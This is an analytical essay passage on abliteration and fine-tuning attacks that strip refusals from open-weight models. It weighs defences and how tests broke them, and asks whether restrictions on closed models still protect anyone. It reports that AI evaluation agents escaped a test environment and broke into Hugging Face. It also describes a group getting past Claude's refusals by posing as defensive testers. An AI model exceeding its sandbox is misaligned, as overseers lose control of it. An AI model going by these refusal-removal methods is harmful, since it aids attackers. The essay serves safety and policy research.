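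### Whether newer models are harder to abliterate

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says that deleting a refusal direction often fails on the latest models. If so, developers might already be training more durable refusals, intentionally or not. Young tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by comparing newer models from four families with their predecessors, using the same tool and search budget on every model. An AI judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

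The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The figures for deleting directions are averages over three versions of the method. The adjusted column subtracts the difference between the two unedited models. The last column is for ARA, the optimisation method.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After deleting directions | Adjusted | After ARA |
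|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | −2.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | +3.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +36.0 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −19.2 | −0.7 |

The adjustment makes a large difference for Mistral. Before the edit, the newer model refused 17.9 points more often than the older one, and afterward it refused slightly less often. The edit therefore lowered the newer model's refusal rate by about 19 points more, so the newer model was easier to change.

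The study can't show a general trend in how hard abliteration is. Averaged over the four families, the adjusted figure is +4.6 points, which suggests that abliteration has become slightly harder, but Young's 95% interval for that average runs from about −32 to +41. The positive average also depends entirely on OLMo. Without it, the average is (−2.4 + 3.7 − 19.2) ÷ 3 ≈ −6.0, which suggests that abliteration has become easier.

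Some of the differences within families are also uncertain. Young ran each search only once on the large models. When Young repeated the searches on two smaller models, refusal rates typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. Gemma's small increase also depended on the choice of requests, since it came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the other 772 requests, which came from public test sets, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one after editing.

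The OLMo increase is the most reliable result in the table. One version of the method left OLMo 2 refusing 3.6% of the requests and Olmo 3.1 refusing 65.0%. More varied wording in the refusals Olmo 3.1 learned from might explain the difference, as in Labunets' experiment, but Young didn't test this.

Even so, Olmo 3.1 resisted only one kind of edit. ARA cut its refusals to 10.8%, and a version someone else had published refused just 0.7%, with little change in average ability. Switching from deleting directions to ARA added about an hour of computing. For models of this size, an ARA search typically took 81 minutes on one data-centre chip, compared with 18 minutes for deleting directions.

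### Defences and the tests that broke them

Researchers have also designed defences specifically against abliteration. Young reviews several that did well in published tests:

- Training a model to withstand deletion of its refusal direction cut the success of that attack on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.
- Training a model to spread its refusal over more of the answer limited the fall in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.
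- Planting misleading directions in Llama 3 8B cut the success of an attack using Heretic from 88.7% to 18%.

Developers who expect people to remove the refusals can also train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests. Young recommends testing defences built around the refusal direction against methods like ARA too. Olmo 3.1, for example, did well against one kind of edit and badly against another.

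Defences against fine-tuning have had more outside testing, and most have done poorly. Their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps in independent tests. Some attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge did even worse. Researchers reversed them with fewer than 100 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues.

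In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Some of the defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others are meant to ruin the model's general abilities if it learns that behaviour, to make it useless to the attacker.

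In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The defences usually delayed the attack without preventing it. At the highest learning rate, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended up almost as harmful as an undefended one. Partial successes included one defence, VAA, that kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and several runs in which the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

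The researchers say this happens because the developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker then studies the model and decides how long to train. A defence built to survive an attack of a certain length may not survive a longer one.

An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that nobody had tested two leading defences, TAR and SEAM, against abliteration, because their designers assumed an attacker would have to train the model. Young cites a test in which abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against fine-tuning defences on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 99% with no defence. Adding a safeguard called ART to TAR made the model relatively more robust to both kinds of attack.

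Choosing between defences is hard because their inventors test them against different attacks and score them differently. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of attack. A shared benchmark would make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though a defence could pass it and still fail against an attack it doesn't include.

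A defence that can be broken could still be useful if it made removing the refusals too expensive for most people. If it made abliteration a hundred times as expensive, the cost for the 70-billion-parameter model in the 2024 experiments would rise from about $5 to $500, which a hobbyist could still pay. For GLM-5.3, it would rise from $4,400 to $440,000, which would rule out nearly everyone who now publishes such models. But the defence would have to deter every group able to pay, because any one of them could put the edited weights online for everyone else to download for free.

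## Do restrictions on closed models still protect anyone?

Anyone whom the vendor of a closed model turns away can now download an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. The obvious conclusion is that the vendor's restrictions only get in the way of honest customers. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. An unrestricted substitute exists.
2. People who want to cause harm can use it.
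3. It is good enough for what they want to do.

The first premise is true. The other two hold only for some people and some tasks. Evidence from 2026 suggests that restrictions still give real protection against what the newest closed models can do on hard tasks, but that this protection fades within months for any particular model.

### Who can use a substitute

Copies of GLM-5.3 without refusals appeared within days of its release, and some tasks don't require removing a model's refusals at all. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly examined Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. But every open substitute matches a closed model from some months earlier, so the first premise doesn't cover abilities that only the latest closed models have.

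Hardware limits who can run the largest models, but people can cause harm with a model that someone else runs. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced 188 AI applications on the web to 543 underlying models and confirmed that 173 of the models were uncensored. One person with some technical skill can serve thousands of customers who have none. The customers have less privacy than they would with a local model, since whoever runs the service can read their requests and the police can seize its records.

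Attackers also need skill, which is harder to buy. An agent that can write an exploit still needs someone to choose a target, notice its mistakes and turn access into money. Agents need less of this help as they improve, but a lack of skill still keeps some would-be attackers from getting much out of a model they could easily download.

The second premise also assumes that people look for a substitute. A criminal group with a budget will look for one, but someone acting on a sudden impulse may ask the assistant already on their phone, get a refusal and stop there. For that person, the best substitute is whatever they would have used without the assistant, perhaps a search engine, even though thousands of refusal-removed models are easy to download.

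### Marginal risk and protective value

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to that from closed models, search engines and other existing means. They asked anyone claiming such a risk to describe the threat and the existing risk and defences, then show what the model adds and how easily the defences could adapt. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that existing research wasn't enough to establish the marginal risk.

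The same reasoning works in reverse for a restriction on a closed model. Its protective value is the success a misuser would have with the closed model unrestricted, minus the success that person would have with the best substitute they would really use:

protective value = U − S

This is different from how well the restriction works on the closed model itself. CyberScoop reported, for example, that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced known flaws nearly 80% of the time without safeguards and 1% of the time with them. For someone with no other option, the safeguards lower the success rate by about 79 points. For someone who also has an open-weight model that succeeds 60% of the time (an invented figure), they lower it by only about 20 points. An almost perfect safeguard can therefore provide little protection.

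People can also use the restricted closed model if they know how to get around its safeguards, or do the work without a language model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that security researchers could already find, without Anthropic's Mythos models, many of the flaws those models were finding. Restricting a model therefore has less effect on experts, who have other ways to do the work, than on less skilled people who depend on it.

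Judging releases by their marginal risk can fail when open-weight developers and closed vendors both do it. A developer publishing weights can argue that closed models already offer the same ability, while a closed vendor can drop its safeguards because the open-weight model is available. Each would add little to what the other had already released, but together they would make the ability available to everyone. A low protective value is therefore a poor reason for all vendors to relax their safeguards at once, because S can depend on what other vendors do.

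### Protective value in five test results

Protective value varies widely across the tests of exploit writing, even though GLM-5.3 is the substitute in every row below. The Z.ai figures come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and the CAISI figures from Vonk.

| Test | Closed model | GLM-5.3 | Protective value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench, complete exploits | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) | 12.2% | 1.5 |
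| CAISI, ExploitGym | 44.4% (best US score) | 9.4% | 35.0 |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 100% (best US score) | 61.1% | 38.9 |
| Z.ai, ExploitBench | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | 54.4% | 23.6 |
| Z.ai, CyberGym, finding known flaws | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | 84.5% | −0.7 |

Judging by the first row, restricting Mythos Preview barely hinders an attacker who has GLM-5.3. The difference between the two models could be due to chance, and it is small in practice even if it is real. If every flaw were equally hard to exploit, an attacker would need 16 attempts with Mythos Preview, or 18 with GLM-5.3, for a 90% chance of at least one working exploit.

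The second row suggests the opposite, because an attacker limited to GLM-5.3 scores 35 points less than one with the best US model. ExploitGym is a different test from ExploitBench, which may explain part of the contrast but not all of it, because CAISI found an even wider gap on ExploitBench itself. CAISI scored the attempts more generously than Anthropic did and compared GLM-5.3 with newer closed models. The best closed model also reached the maximum score of 100%, so its real lead over GLM-5.3 may be larger than 38.9 points.

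How much the restrictions protect people still depends on the task. GLM-5.3 did as well as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, where models look for known flaws, so withholding Mythos 5 for that purpose alone would achieve nothing. The models differ much more at writing exploits. It isn't clear whether Z.ai tested the closed models with their safeguards off. If safeguards lowered their scores, the last two rows understate how much protection comes from restricting them.

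All five rows use GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it. An edited copy might be slightly worse at exploits, which would raise the protective value a little. For attackers who can't rent a server, the best substitute is a smaller model, so the protective value is probably much higher.

### How quickly the value falls

Restrictions on a closed model protect people less each time someone publishes the weights of a better model. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores offer a way to track this for one closed model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%.

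| Weights public from | Open-weight model | Score | Gap to Mythos 5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 53.6 |
| Late July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 45.8 |
| Late August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 23.6 |

On this test, the value of restricting Mythos 5 fell by more than half in just over ten weeks. The first two scores are reliable because UK AISI / CAISI measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3.

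The gap between closed and open-weight models widens again when a vendor releases a stronger closed model. In the spring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview beat every other model it evaluated on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but the best US model had achieved a perfect score on CAISI's version of that benchmark. A vendor that applies the same restriction to each new model can therefore keep protecting people, even though restricting any one model only protects them temporarily.

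Scores that give partial credit can understate how much a restriction still prevents. Kimi K3 earned its 32% entirely from intermediate steps. In all 41 tasks, it failed to reach arbitrary code execution, the last stage of an exploit, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached that stage in an average of 20 tasks. In July, restricting those models therefore kept attackers from using models whose rate of complete exploits was about 49 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's. Zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as about 9%, which would still leave a wide gap.

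Long attacks gave a similar result. On the simulated company network that AISI also used for GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. These rates are rough because there were so few runs, but restrictions on closed models probably protect more against a complete break-in than against a single exploit.

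### From benchmark success to harm

A 35-point gap on a benchmark doesn't mean 35% fewer victims, because the models in these tests work on a flaw or network someone has prepared for them, and no defender interrupts. Real attackers also have to reach the target, avoid detection and profit from the result. If one of those steps usually stops them, a model that writes better exploits won't help them much.

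A small gap can also matter more than it appears to. Even a few extra successes could cause a lot of damage, because an attacker can use one exploit for a popular browser against many people. And many crimes need no exploit. A fraudster who wants persuasive emails may get all they need from a model that would score zero on ExploitBench, so the third premise becomes true for fraud long before it does for breaking into a well-defended network.

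Harm also depends on how many people attempt it. Restrictions that stop only casual users can still prevent much misuse if there are many such users, but these restrictions will do little about the rare, skilled attacker who can do the most damage. Benchmarks measure ability per attempt, not how many people would try. Lambert noted that nobody had tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October, but little is known about how many people would attempt one.

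### Willingness and practical help in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

A model that complies with a request may still give a useless answer. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, scored compliance and usefulness separately in the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were copies with their safety training removed.

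To judge whether an answer gave practical help, the testers compared it with what a competent person could have found online in a similar time, which they collected by having an agent run equivalent web searches. This directly measures the model's marginal risk over a search engine. By that standard, about a third of all answers gave meaningful help.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Counting these warnings as refusals would overstate the models' safety. If none of the outright refusals gave meaningful help, about three quarters of the other answers did.

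The two edited models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Those figures measure only how often the models complied. A small model with no refusals can answer every question and still tell the user nothing they couldn't find with a web search, or state wrong answers confidently.

Ordinary models also differed greatly in how often they complied, and open models weren't consistently more compliant than closed ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Someone refused by Claude might therefore get an answer from another ordinary model without looking for an edited one. Models complied with 17% of requests that expressed a wish to do harm and 42% of those presented as research, though the technical content was the same.

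These results support the first premise and part of the second, but they don't show how much protection the restrictions provide, because the testers didn't measure what the closed models could do without their safeguards. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each test was a single text question with no follow-up or tools, so the results probably understate what a persistent user could get and don't cover agents.

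### Which models attackers have chosen

In most of the published cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers used something other than local models without refusals. If these models were the obvious choice for misuse, attackers should already have moved to them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. A state-backed group could surely have run an open-weight model on its own servers, but this one chose a closed model whose provider could ban it. It got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to do defensive testing. AISI later estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones on hacking at the time, and the group may have thought the extra ability was worth the risk of losing its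 accounts.

Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used malware against Ukraine that sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosting service. The model's weights were open, but it did not run locally and its refusals had not been removed. The attackers apparently needed only short lists of commands, which an ordinary model would write.

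Serious cases of misuse in 2026 still involve closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* begins with the disclosure that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Every case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report also involves misuse of its own models.

Uncensored models appear mainly in cheap services, such as the home-made substitutes for the criminal chatbots WormGPT and FraudGPT described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The substitutes appealed largely because of their price. The web applications in the same study included some for erotic role-play, for which a small model is often good enough.

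Interest in larger open-weight models was growing by June 2026. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. They were mostly looking for prompts that worked on the official model. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin gave the main reasons to run it locally instead: an attacker can remove the guardrails, train the model for particular targets and hide every request from providers.

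These cases can't be used to estimate how misuse is divided between closed and open models. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude but not of a model run locally, while researchers who search for uncensored models will find them. Nearly all the cases also date from before GLM-5.3's weights were public. They show that some capable attackers preferred closed models when the gap between open and closed models was wider, which is evidence against the third premise for that period. As the gap narrows, the privacy of a local model should matter more in attackers' choice.

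The same cases also count against refusals, since each attacker got some help from the closed model before the vendor acted. The vendors did have a record of the activity, which they could use to ban the accounts and warn victims. An attacker who moves to a local model may succeed less often but no longer leaves that record. U − S doesn't include this loss, so a restriction that drives attackers off a closed service could reduce their success and still make them harder to catch.

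### The value of a few months' delay

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos Preview as a way to give defenders time. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as well as the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, included $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to organisations that maintain open-source software.

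The head start lasted almost five months, from the announcement in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence that restricting a closed model can protect people even when a substitute is certain to arrive. During those months, defenders were removing flaws that attackers without such a model couldn't use one to exploit.

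How much protection this gave depends on how many of the flaws defenders fixed in time. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and millions of users may have to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. ExploitBench measures how well models write exploits for known flaws, so people who update late could be in more danger once GLM-5.3 is available.

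If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, a quarter are left after four months and a sixteenth after eight. Cutting the delay from eight months to four would therefore leave attackers four times as many flaws. The repair rate is an assumption, but AISI's measurements show that the delay is getting shorter. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

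Delay does little to protect machines that nobody updates. A hospital scanner with software from 2015 will have the same flaws in August as in April. For its owner, the restriction only postpones the danger, unless the warning leads someone to disconnect or replace the scanner.

### When the restrictions stop a defender

Restrictions can also hinder people responding to an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped a test environment built for ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios reported that Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on US models blocked its requests.

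An investigator may need a model to explain malicious code, reconstruct how an intruder moved through the network, or test whether the same route is still open. A model can't easily distinguish such requests from an attacker's.

The harm a restriction does to defenders can be estimated in the same way as its protective value, as the difference between how well they would do with the unrestricted closed model and how well they do with the best substitute. Hugging Face's loss may have been modest, because GLM-5.2 was available and was then among the best open-weight models for hacking. If open-weight models keep getting closer to the frontier, restrictions will stop fewer attackers and deprive fewer defenders of something they can't get elsewhere.

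The two don't shrink equally for everyone, though. Hugging Face hosts AI models and has staff who know how to use them. A small hospital in the middle of a break-in is unlikely to set up a model that needs several data-centre chips, and it may have rules against sending patient records to an unfamiliar hosting company. Criminals don't follow such rules. In such a case the restriction could hinder the defender more than the attacker, and so do more harm than good.

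Hugging Face's experience is a single incident, reported by the company itself. It shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, but not how often they do or how much a stronger model would have helped the investigation. It also isn't evidence that defenders need edited models, since nothing in the account suggests that the company had removed GLM-5.2's refusals.

### Verified access as a way to serve both

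Vendors have tried to reduce this problem by identifying defenders in advance and restricting them less. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. In June 2026 OpenAI made one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and Axios reported that it outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests.

Restricting access to the best US model makes sense when it can do something no open-weight model can. Giving it to a few hundred verified security teams lets defenders use the ability while most attackers go without. The vendor checks who the customer is instead of relying on the model to infer a stranger's intentions. The vendor also keeps records, so it can withdraw access from a member who misuses the model.

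Such a programme would have helped Hugging Face only if it had already been a member with access to a suitable model, because incidents leave no time to apply. Vendors could shorten the wait by letting organisations register before they need help, or by keeping staff on duty to approve urgent requests. Either would help large companies more than a volunteer who maintains small but widely used software and has never heard of the programme.

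Admitting more of the defenders who might need the programme weakens the protection that the restriction provides. Each new member adds accounts that an attacker can steal and employees who might misuse their access. A vendor can carefully check 50 organisations, but probably not 50,000.

Z.ai tried a partial solution during its two-week delay. Baptista and Chen reported that it promised to widen its group of selected partners later, in language similar to Glasswing's. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, who would get a report on the flaws without running the model themselves. This could suit small projects well, because maintainers need to know about flaws in their own code and have little use for a general ability to attack other people's code. Closed vendors could offer the same service for as long as their models stay ahead.

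Vonk's more basic objection is that the vendor decides who gets the unrestricted model. Keeping the weights closed prevents some misuse, but it also makes every defender dependent on a company that can raise prices, change its rules or refuse a customer because of its country. Independent admission rules and a right of appeal would reduce some of these risks but wouldn't remove the dependence. An organisation that considers this dependence unacceptable will want an open-weight model even if the closed one is better.

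### Anthropic, Brockman, Huang and Delangue

Fasano and colleagues are right that GLM-5.3 increases what attackers can do, and Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks sensible in hindsight. But Fasano and colleagues' scores imply that restricting Mythos Preview now gives little further protection on exploit writing. The argument for restrictions still applies to Anthropic's newer models, but only until someone publishes weights that match them.

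Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3's launch page in the warning, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

"Accelerate" is a fair word for what the tests suggest, because attackers get each ability sooner than they otherwise would. The warning fits GLM-5.3 better than Kimi K3, which failed to complete a single exploit in July. The warning came weeks after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face by accident. No restriction on customers could have prevented that, because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

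Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in a speech in Beijing in July 2025 that China's open-source AI is a catalyst for global progress and gives every country and industry a chance to take part. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them, but they do benefit countries and companies that will never train a frontier model of their own. A developer can accept Huang's argument for publishing weights in general and still hold back an unusually dangerous model while defenders prepare, as Z.ai did for two weeks.

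Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that open AI lets researchers, civil society and policymakers counterbalance large companies. His own company's breach has since given him a more concrete example, because its investigators had an open-weight model available when closed models refused to help. The example supports publishing capable models with their ordinary safeguards. It is a much weaker argument for hosting copies that someone has edited and advertised for attacks, because the investigators apparently didn't need one.
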